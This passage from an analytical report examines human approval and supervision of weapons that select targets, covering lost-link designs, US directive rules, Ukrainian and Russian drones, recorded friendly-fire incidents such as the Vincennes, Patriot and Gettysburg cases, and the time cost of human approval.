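These weapons mainly attack objects, which makes their targets easier to identify and a faulty weapon safer to approach. An incoming rocket is small, fast and on a course that few harmless things follow, whereas a person with a rifle may be a guard, a hunter or someone trying to surrender. A technician can also walk up to a faulty gun that fires only at fast-moving objects in the air, but could be shot approaching one that fires at people.

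American policy encourages this pattern. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend occupied sites or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks and target only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Materiel can still have people inside it, as did the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

### What remote supervision loses

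Armed forces have good reasons to move the supervisor elsewhere. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Bondar and Mande use the case to argue for pulling people back to remote stations and eventually letting them supervise rather than control. They also note that each small attack drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people. An army that wants many more drones without many more operators will be tempted to give each supervisor several weapons.

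That saving slows the supervisor's reaction to faults. Suppose one person checks ten batteries in turn, looking at each screen for six seconds. If a fault begins just after the supervisor looks away, it can go unseen for 54 seconds, and a battery firing every five seconds would launch 11 missiles in that time. An alarm that worked independently of the faulty software would shorten the wait, but ten batteries would also produce more false alarms than one.

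Unlike a supervisor on site, a remote supervisor has no cable to the weapon, no direct view of the sky and no way to physically disconnect it. The supervisor relies on a radio link for both the picture and the stop button, and the enemy can attack both. Scharre, in a footnote that credits John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute, compares a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a "mad guard dog". Even if it never attacks the wrong target, friendly forces have to stay out of its way, much as they would if the area had been mined by accident.

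The 2023 directive goes some way towards accepting this arrangement. The 2012 exemption covered weapons that defended crewed vehicles and staffed installations. The current one also covers "networked defense", in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects, and the defence of vehicles and vessels with no crew. The weapons must still have a supervisor, but that person no longer has to be close enough to disable them. The change makes sense if the aim is to defend more things, but it removes the most dependable backup to the stop button.

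### When contact is lost

A supervised weapon that loses its link has no supervisor. Unless it stops, it becomes fully autonomous for as long as the silence lasts, and an enemy with a jammer can decide when that happens. Designers therefore have to choose in advance what the weapon will do:

- A *fail-safe* weapon stops attacking new targets. It may go home, circle until the link returns, land or destroy itself.
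- A *fail-dangerous* weapon attacks only to defend itself.
- A *fail-deadly* weapon goes on selecting and attacking targets as before.

Fail-safe behaviour prevents an unreachable weapon from starting a new unsanctioned attack, provided the software that enforces it still works. But it also makes a cheap jammer a good defence against the weapon. Most of today's uncrewed systems depend on their communication links anyway, and many "become scrap" when they lose them, as CSIS puts it, falling out of the sky or drifting off course. Fail-safe behaviour also doesn't remove all danger, because an armed drone that falls on a street can still explode.

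Even an exception for self-defence gives the enemy a way to provoke an attack. During a tense standoff, a hostile aircraft could jam a patrolling drone and then fly straight at it. If the drone fires, it may start a battle that no commander wanted. Allowing the drone only to evade or to jam the other aircraft's sensors would avoid most of this danger, though it would mean losing some drones.

Fail-deadly designs are attractive because they make jamming pointless. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes arrangements that would retaliate even after an attack had destroyed the national leadership. In a conventional weapon, such a design means that a person loses the ability to correct a fault just when the enemy is interfering with the equipment and faults are perhaps most likely.

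The weapon also has to detect when it has lost contact with its operator. Under a veto, silence normally counts as permission, so the launcher can't distinguish an operator who has no objection from one whose radio has failed. Engineers can fix this with a *heartbeat*, a signal that the control station sends continually to show that the link is working. If the signal stops for ten seconds, a fail-safe weapon stops firing. During those ten seconds, the battery in the example could still launch two missiles. A shorter timeout would prevent one or both launches but would also shut the battery down during brief, harmless interruptions. The heartbeat can continue when nobody is watching unless the operator has to do something to keep it going.

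CNAS estimates that a person could authorise attacks on newly discovered targets over a connection comparable to a 1990s 56K dial-up modem. At that speed, a compressed picture of 70 kilobytes takes 10 seconds to arrive, which is too slow for intercepting a rocket but acceptable for attacking a parked launcher. A weapon that needs only an occasional picture and a yes or no is therefore harder to disable by jamming than one that a pilot steers by live video. However, it cannot get approval if there is no connection at all, as often happens underwater even without enemy interference.

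### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 text, the latest public version, omits this rule and has no other rule specifically for semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact.

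The Department of Defense still applies its general rule that a weapon must break off its attack or request input from an operator if it cannot finish the attack within the intended limits. A weapon that loses its link to the operator may therefore continue if it can still finish the attack within those limits.

The definitions replace part of the old rule. A drone whose designers intend it to pick new targets whenever the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs senior approval. The 2012 text also allowed officials to approve autonomous weapons, so the practical difference may be small. But the plain instruction that an engineer could follow and a tester could check is gone.

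The exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles assumes that an operator can step in. If a drone loses contact, the operator can't, and the directive does not make clear whether the exemption still applies while the drone continues to defend itself. A revised directive should settle this, because a drone is most likely to need its defences when somebody is jamming its communications.

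### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack

Ukraine has found a limited way around jamming. The pilot flies a small drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch of the image and steers the drone to keep it in view. If jamming or a hill cuts the signal during the last few hundred metres, the drone continues towards the target by itself. This *last-stage guidance* is much easier to build than software that finds its own targets, because it only has to follow something a person has already found.

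Bondar's earlier study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If these figures are right, about 100 drones with autonomous navigation could achieve 70 hits, which would take 350 to 700 ordinary drones. The figures do not come from a controlled trial, and results must vary with pilot, weather and jamming. Still, even half that improvement would explain why Ukrainian units want the technology.

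A drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator chose is still semi-autonomous under the directive. The definition allows "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets", so long as the operator keeps control over which targets the weapon attacks. The drone resembles a homing missile in this respect, although its operator has often had a better look at the target than a missile crew would. The period without control is also short, since a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds.

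The answer changes if the software does more than follow the marked object:

| What the drone does after losing contact | Probable class under the directive |
|---|---|
| Continues towards the vehicle that the operator marked | Semi-autonomous |
| Loses it behind smoke, then finds the same vehicle again | Semi-autonomous |
| Switches to another vehicle in a column that the operator selected as a group | Semi-autonomous, if the group was specific enough |
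| Searches the road for any vehicle of the same type | Autonomous |

In the second case, a simple tracker may confuse the vehicle that went into the smoke with another that comes out. If it follows an ambulance by mistake, the attack is unsanctioned, even though the weapon is still semi-autonomous. Better recognition software could reject the ambulance, but it could also search for a replacement target, so the improvement that makes the drone safer also gives its owners an easy way to make it autonomous. The semi-autonomous and autonomous versions may differ only in a software setting, which an outsider would be unlikely to see.

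A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" falsely suggests continuous human oversight, which even many existing weapons lack, and prefers to stress human judgment before the weapon is used. This is fair for last-stage guidance, since nobody supervises an artillery shell during its last 20 seconds either. The argument is less persuasive for a battery that goes on choosing targets for hours, because the person who switched it on could not have judged any of those targets individually.

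### Russia's V2U

The Russian V2U attack drone appears to go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, examined its parts and reported in June 2025 that it has a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor often used to run image recognition on small machines. The drone also compares what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain, so it can navigate without satellite signals.

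The hardware is good evidence that the V2U can process images on board and could run software that recognises targets. HUR's further claim, that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself, is plausible, but the hardware does not show how operators configured the drone for a particular flight. They might have given it the coordinates of one building, a list of vehicle types, or permission to attack anything that resembled a target in a certain area. A person would clearly have chosen the specific target only if the drone was given the coordinates. Investigators could tell these cases apart from recovered software or mission files, but usually not from video of a drone hitting a truck.

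CSIS says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U coming closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements seem to conflict, but end-to-end autonomy is a higher standard than the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It requires a drone to receive a goal, plan its own route, find the target and decide how to strike it, while the American definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets without further human input. A fairly crude drone could meet the American definition by flying a fixed route and diving at the first object its software labels a truck.

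On the public evidence, the V2U probably has at least one mode in which it selects its own targets. How often Russia uses that mode, and how often the drone chooses correctly, is much less certain. Ukrainian officials have the best access to the wreckage, but they have a reason to emphasise the danger, and Russian developers have a reason to exaggerate what their product can do.

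## What happened in recorded weapon failures

Most public accounts of weapons attacking the wrong target concern air defence, where armed forces have long experience with automatic firing and a mistake often leaves the wreckage of a friendly aircraft. The few cases include both semi-autonomous and supervised autonomous weapons, so we can ask for each one whether the other design would have helped.

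| Date | Weapon | What it hit | Deaths | Who or what decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Missiles from USS Vincennes | Iranian airliner | 290 | The captain |
| February 1991 | Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett | USS Missouri | 0 | Apparently the gun, in an automatic mode |
| June 1996 | Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer | US A-6 | 0 | An officer gave the order, but the gun chose the object |
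| March 2003 | Patriot battery | British Tornado | 2 | The crew, relying on the software's label |
| March 2003 | Missile from a US F-16 | Patriot radar | 0 | The pilot |
| April 2003 | Patriot battery | US F/A-18 | 1 | The battery, in automatic mode |
| October 2007 | South African anti-aircraft gun | Soldiers nearby | 9 | Probably nobody |
| December 2024 | Missiles from USS Gettysburg | US F/A-18 | 0 | The captain |
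| March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces, possibly a fighter | Three US F-15Es | 0 | Not public |
| December 2026 | US aircraft | US F-16 | 0 | Not public |

### The British Tornado

A Patriot battery can work as either kind of weapon. It is semi-autonomous in its semi-automatic mode and supervised autonomous in its automatic mode.

Early on 23 March 2003 (24 March in some accounts), during the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's operators thought it was heading for them.

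The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traced the error to several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query and identified the aircraft as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew had little outside information about what was in the sky.

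The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

In this account, people decided to fire, so the case is usually counted as a failure of human approval. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) leaves some doubt about which mode the system was in. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that commanders changed procedures after this accident so that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that some were already using it.

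Whether the crew had to approve the shot or could only veto it may matter less than it seems, because a crew that believes the system's label for the target will allow the shot either way. A second source of information would have helped, as would a rule that made the crew wait. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the rules allowed crews to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

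On 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf fired a radar-homing missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had apparently locked on to the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar and injured nobody. The pilot controlled the decision to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would have added nothing. The aircraft's equipment could detect that a radar was tracking it, but the pilot misjudged whose radar it was. Even a pilot who knew it was a Patriot would have had some reason for alarm.

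### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could leave its software in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. This in effect added a crude approval step to a weapon designed to fire without one. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

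On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. An American radar aircraft had identified them as friendly. The Patriot system near Karbala was also tracking them but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the radar aircraft's. It then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, an error called mode confusion. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot of the leading F/A-18.

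The accounts differ on what the software had detected. CNA (2018) reports that it misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no missile. In this account, the Patriot's interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

The difference affects how a careful operator could have discovered the error. If the software had misread the aircraft, comparing its track with the one from the radar aircraft could have exposed the mistake. If the track was a phantom, there was no aircraft at that spot to identify, and the operator would have needed to notice that the supposed missile did not appear elsewhere or behave like a missile.

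This is the clearest case in which the mode mattered. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers without firing them. Somebody would still have had to authorise the shot, and might well have done so. CNA found that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order and had not been monitoring the information that identified the aircraft as friendly.

The crew also had a veto in theory, because a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, saying that enough evidence was available at the time. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew what they had hit. Hawley is probably right about the blame, because a person who thinks an interceptor is heading for a ballistic missile has no reason to abort it.

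The Air Force then withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that permission from above often takes too long when a ballistic missile is coming in, so the decision effectively took the batteries out of the fight. There were no accidents under this strictest form of human control, but no more ballistic missiles came either, which Hawley calls lucky.

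### What Hawley found about training and trust

After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who helped investigate that question, places much of the blame on decisions the Army made long before 2003.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been a warhead. The Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar returns. Its automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement, so they mostly choose between leaving it on and switching it off.

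When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step. Hawley says self-congratulation after the war led to complacency, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them for less time, although supervising an automatic weapon can require more expertise than operating a manual one. Training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice at deciding when the software might be wrong.

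Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The rules required "positive human control" but never defined it clearly, and officials could claim to meet them by having "a warm body" at the console. Checking that someone was there would not show whether that person would ever refuse a target.

This is a personal account by someone who had warned against automatic mode in 1992, so it emphasises the warnings the Army ignored. But other evidence supports it. The British inquiry independently criticised training that encouraged trust in the system, and the Army's own board objected to the reliance on drills. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team also told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

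The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. Trainees learned to question the software's classifications. But by 2017, Hawley still found that training was too short and that routine reassignments moved people out of the job before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

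Hawley would keep automatic fire, because a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm crews who insisted on handling each target themselves. In such an attack, distrusting the software would be as dangerous as trusting it too much. Hawley advises building trust gradually, for particular situations in which crews have seen the system work. Because this takes time, crews are unlikely to have that trust on the first day of a war.

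### The Vincennes and other human mistakes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain authorised the firing of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

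The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending and accelerating towards them, but the recordings showed it climbing at a speed normal for an airliner. It was also transmitting a civilian code, although one operator reported a military code as well, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty thought stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

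Aegis did not fire until the captain authorised it, so this was a serious failure of human approval. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's correct identification, which slightly overstates what Aegis did. It supplied the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. This was harder because the large screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read it from a small numerical display and work out whether it was rising or falling.

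An automatic mode might have spared the airliner if its rules had allowed it to fire only at fast, descending aircraft. If the rules had relied on the crew's own label of "hostile", the result would have been the same. A better comparison is with a nearby frigate, USS Sides, whose captain watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. He had much the same evidence as the crew that fired, and perhaps reached the opposite conclusion because he was not in the middle of a gun battle.

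People also make such mistakes without a combat system. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had allowed the helicopters into the area, but the controller speaking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) cites an investigation that identified 130 human errors behind the accident.

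Two of CNA's cases test Scharre's claim that a person who decides on each attack can stop a failure from spreading. At Nasiriyah in March 2003, Marines told the crew of an American A-10 aircraft that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, but a company of Marines had crossed it. The A-10 made at least eight attacks on what the crew took for pickup trucks, and about 20 minutes passed before anyone detected the possible mistake. American fire killed at least ten Marines. The crew could have reconsidered before each attack, but nothing they saw changed their minds.

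In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, the crew of an American drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and wrongly concluded that they posed a threat. Analysts watching the video had reported children, but their reports never reached the troops deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. When the pilots saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, they stopped and reported possible civilian casualties. The attack killed or injured 23 civilians, and would probably have harmed more if the pilots had carried on. Human control limited this failure after the first missiles hit, but hours of watching had not prevented it.

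### Guns that fired at the wrong thing

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles in the last seconds before they hit. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a reflective material, to confuse the radar of an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

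The Pentagon's *Depleted Uranium in the Gulf (II)* (2000), a report on veterans' health, includes an official account of the accident because Phalanx ammunition contained depleted uranium. It says the gun was in "automatic target-acquisition mode" and that nobody was hurt. A British ship, HMS Gloucester, shot down the missile.

A person approving the shot might have noticed that the Missouri was in the line of fire. But a real missile was in the air, and an operator expecting it might have approved the chaff as a target. A supervisor could at best have shortened the burst. A Phalanx fires 50 or more rounds a second, so it would have fired at least 25 rounds even if the supervisor had reacted in half a second.

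The second accident happened during an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996. An American A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators reportedly concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of its engagement area.

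The officer had approved firing, but not at the object the gun locked onto. A homing missile that finds its target after launch has the same weakness. An approval step would have helped only if it had come after the gun locked on and had shown the officer which object the gun was tracking. There was no attack to stop, so the few extra seconds would have done no harm.

A worse accident occurred at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa on 12 October 2007. During an exercise, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of control while firing and killed nine soldiers. The South African military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure involving a small pin. Some early reports blamed the gun's computer, and people still cite the case as a robot attacking its crew, but there is no good public evidence that the gun had selected the soldiers as targets.

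Reports disagree on how long anyone had to stop the gun. Some describe a burst of 15 to 20 rounds. The two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second, so a burst of that size would have lasted around one second, too short for anybody to veto it. Other reports said that the gun emptied two 250-round magazines, which would have taken nearly half a minute. That would have left time for a veto, but these reports said that an officer tried to shut the gun down and could not. Requiring approval for each target would not have helped either, because the failure was in the machinery that aimed the gun.

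### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighter jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the carrier's strike group that night. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

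The data link that shares the positions of friendly forces had been out for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The system that identifies friendly aircraft also kept failing, and the sailors on duty did not know. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so anything still in the air looked suspicious.

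Investigators nevertheless held people mainly responsible. They concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports their finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the accident to a lack of joint training. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

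The published findings do not specify the mode in which Aegis was operating. They describe the captain deciding to engage, which suggests human approval but does not establish the control setting. It is also impossible to say whether an automatic mode would have held fire, because that depends on the rules the crew had entered and how the software had classified the aircraft.

The accident also shows how slowly supervisors can react. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to hold or cease fire. The investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, but the launches were only about a minute apart, so an order would have had to come within that minute to keep the second crew out of danger. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly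 aircraft but did not fire.

The identification fault also affected ships other than the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, so this was a possible common-mode failure, though only one shot down a friendly aircraft. Crews on the other ships may have noticed the faulty information and allowed for it, or never encountered the same combination of problems.

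### The losses of 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdown to Kuwaiti "air defenses", a term that suggests a missile battery. However, people familiar with the matter told reporters that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If so, the accident probably resembles the Black Hawk shootdown more than the Patriot ones.

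Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that Iranian pilots later said their raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They made the claim on Iranian state television and had an obvious reason to claim the credit, but their account fits the American statement that Iranian aircraft were attacking at the time. None of this establishes how the Kuwaitis identified their targets or whether software recommended them.

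A US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after Iran had launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces. Two days later, the US military said that, in its preliminary assessment, another American aircraft had brought the jet down, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. The control mode is not public, so the loss is not yet evidence for or against either design.

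On the same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). The new term could also describe a strike on the wrong building. Researchers will find it harder to count friendly-fire accidents unless official reports also state who was hit.

### What so few cases can show

The death counts from the first seven cases in the table are very weak evidence about which design is safer, because one case accounts for nearly all the deaths. Those seven cases killed 302 people, 290 of them on the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down. That one case makes human approval look far more dangerous than automatic fire. Most of the other 12 deaths came from the South African gun, whose failure probably had little to do with either kind of control.

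The Patriot figures from 2003 are better because they include the engagements that went right. Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. (Hawley describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, but the Defense Science Board counted nine real missiles.) If every engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two in 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 41,000 coalition flights do not narrow that range, because nobody knows how many of them gave a battery a real opportunity to make a mistake.

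The two accidents also cannot show which mode is safer. That comparison would require knowing how many hours batteries spent in each mode, how many real missiles they faced and how many aircraft were nearby. Armed forces tend to use automatic modes when attacks are fast and heavy, so a higher accident rate in those modes might be due more to those conditions than to the design.

The cases are also a biased sample. A downed American jet has a known owner, a crew that may survive to give evidence, and a navy or air force that wants to know what happened, all of which may be missing when a drone mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. The record therefore includes many friendly aircraft and few civilians on the ground, although according to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. The record also contains almost nothing on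 weapons that search for targets over land by themselves.

The largest gap in the record is accidents that operators prevented. Suppose one force's software proposes 20 attacks on friendly aircraft, and its operators refuse 18. Another force uses better software in automatic mode, which makes only two such mistakes, and nobody stops either. Both forces lose two aircraft, so their accident lists would look the same. The first force's list would omit the 18 refusals, which are the whole benefit of human approval.

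A few near misses become public, but they can be hard to interpret. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired missiles at an American drone but missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The third aircraft that the Gettysburg targeted may instead have survived because somebody recognised the mistake. A list of losses would omit both cases.

Likewise, nobody counts the times when an automatic weapon correctly ignored an airliner that a frightened crew would have attacked. People make many identification mistakes. By CNA's count, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many of those incidents involved operators who misidentified their own side.

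These cases are therefore better evidence of how each design can fail than of how often it does. A single accident can show that a crew may approve a false label, or that an automatic battery may fire when its commander only meant to prepare. To estimate the rates, armed forces would need to record refused and aborted attacks as carefully as completed ones. The repository of near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could help, but crews have little reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed. Software that automatically logged every target an operator refused, and what it later turned out to be, would probably give better figures.

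## How much time human control costs

Accident lists also omit missiles that get past defenses because someone is still deciding whether to fire. This lost time is much of what Scharre calls the "potential disadvantage of keeping a human in the loop".

The time a person takes to approve attacks affects both *latency*, the delay before one attack, and *throughput*, the number of attacks a weapon can make in a given time. Adding a second person to approve attacks can increase throughput, but each attack still has to wait while somebody looks at the target.

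An approval rule nearly always adds latency. It reduces throughput only if reviewing a target takes longer than the weapon's other steps, or if the weapon stands idle during the review. A supervisor with a veto doesn't add latency or reduce throughput, unless designers make the weapon pause before firing to give the supervisor time to use the veto.

### One fast missile

A ship's radar cannot see past the horizon, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it is close. With heights in metres, the range in kilometres at which the radar can first see it is roughly:

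*range = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from up to about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 93 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second takes about 33 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the ship's computers need 10 seconds to confirm that the object is a missile and work out where to aim. The ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away, because wreckage from a closer hit could still reach the ship. The crew must therefore launch within about 85 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or 29 seconds for the faster one. After the computers' 10 seconds, the crew has about 75 seconds to decide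 in the first case and 19 in the second.

An approval that takes 5 to 10 seconds therefore fits in both cases, but it can leave no time for another try. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at a time and needs 3 seconds after each to see whether it hit.

| Approval rule | Shots at the slower missile | Shots at the faster missile |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 6 | 2 |
| 5 seconds, once for each incoming missile | 6 | 2 |
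| 10 seconds, once for each incoming missile | 6 | 1 |
| 5 seconds, before every shot | 4 | 1 |
| 10 seconds, before every shot | 3 | 1 |

If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of hitting, two shots stop the faster missile 91% of the time and one shot stops it 70% of the time. Losing the second shot more than triples the chance that the missile gets through, from 9% to 30%. Against the slower missile, even the strictest rule in the table allows three shots, which leaves about a 3% chance that the missile gets through.

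The wording of the approval rule matters as much as the operator's speed. If the crew approves an incoming missile as a target and lets the ship keep firing until the missile is destroyed, they lose nothing by taking 5 seconds to approve. The system is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Requiring a new approval before the second shot adds little protection unless the first shot revealed something about the target.

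A force can also make up for lost time. The ship could fire two interceptors together after a 10-second approval, which restores the 91% chance of interception but always uses two interceptors, compared with an average of 1.3 when firing one at a time. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle see the missile from about 400 kilometres away. That would give the crew nearly eight minutes against the faster missile, so adding a sensor can gain far more time than speeding up the operator.

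The operator could also start reviewing while the computers are still confirming the track. This reduces or eliminates the added delay, but the information is worst in those first seconds. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 thought the Patriot's software would probably have corrected its label for the aircraft if the crew had waited. Some of the approval time therefore improves the decision even if the operator does nothing with it, because the radar keeps collecting data.

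None of these measures helps against a rocket fired at a tank from close range, because the rocket arrives before anyone could approve a shot at it. The crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch the defence on.

### Many targets at once

A *saturation attack* has more incoming weapons than the defender can handle one at a time. Here throughput matters more than latency.

In another illustrative case, a defender has 60 seconds to attack a large group of incoming missiles. The weapon can attack only one missile at a time, and each attack takes 3 seconds, so it can attack 20 without waiting for approval. If it waits for a 5-second human approval before each attack, each missile takes 8 seconds and the weapon can attack only 7. If one 5-second approval covers the whole group, 55 seconds remain and it can attack 18.

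| Arrangement | Targets attacked in 60 seconds | Human review of each |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 20 | None |
| One approval for the whole group | 18 | About 0.3 seconds on average |
| Two people approving in parallel, each working ahead of the weapon | 18 | 5 seconds |
| Veto, with a 10-second warning before each shot | 16 | 5 seconds for at most 11 of them |
| One person approving, working ahead of the weapon | 11 | 5 seconds |
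| One person approving, weapon waits each time | 7 | 5 seconds |

Much of the loss in the last row comes from bad organisation. The operator could review the second target while the weapon is attacking the first, which raises the total from 7 to 11 with no loss of scrutiny. A second operator raises it to 18, as many as group approval allows, while still giving every target 5 seconds of review. This assumes that the two operators never review the same target and that both have good information. A force short of time can therefore sometimes add people instead of dropping the review.

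Once the operator is the slowest part of the system, faster weapons don't help. If the defender could attack four targets at a time, the machine alone could handle 80 in the minute, but one person approving each target would still limit it to 11.

Group approval is reasonable when all the targets are hostile for the same reason. If 18 missiles have just risen from the same enemy launch site, the operator can judge them together. If the group is 17 missiles and a friendly aircraft flying nearby, the operator is unlikely to find the aircraft in 5 seconds. A good display would help by marking the object whose speed, height or origin differs from the rest, so that the operator can spend most of the 5 seconds on it.

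In the veto row, a new target appears every 3 seconds but the supervisor needs 5 seconds to examine each one, so the weapon attacks at least five of the 16 without any review. Falling behind therefore lets mistaken attacks go ahead, rather than letting real missiles through as it does when a human must approve each attack. Which error is worse depends on what else is in the sky.

In a longer attack, a shortage of throughput also turns into latency, because targets queue for approval. If targets appear at random and reviews vary in length in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average delay in minutes, including the review itself, is:

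*average delay = 1 / (reviews per minute − new targets per minute)*

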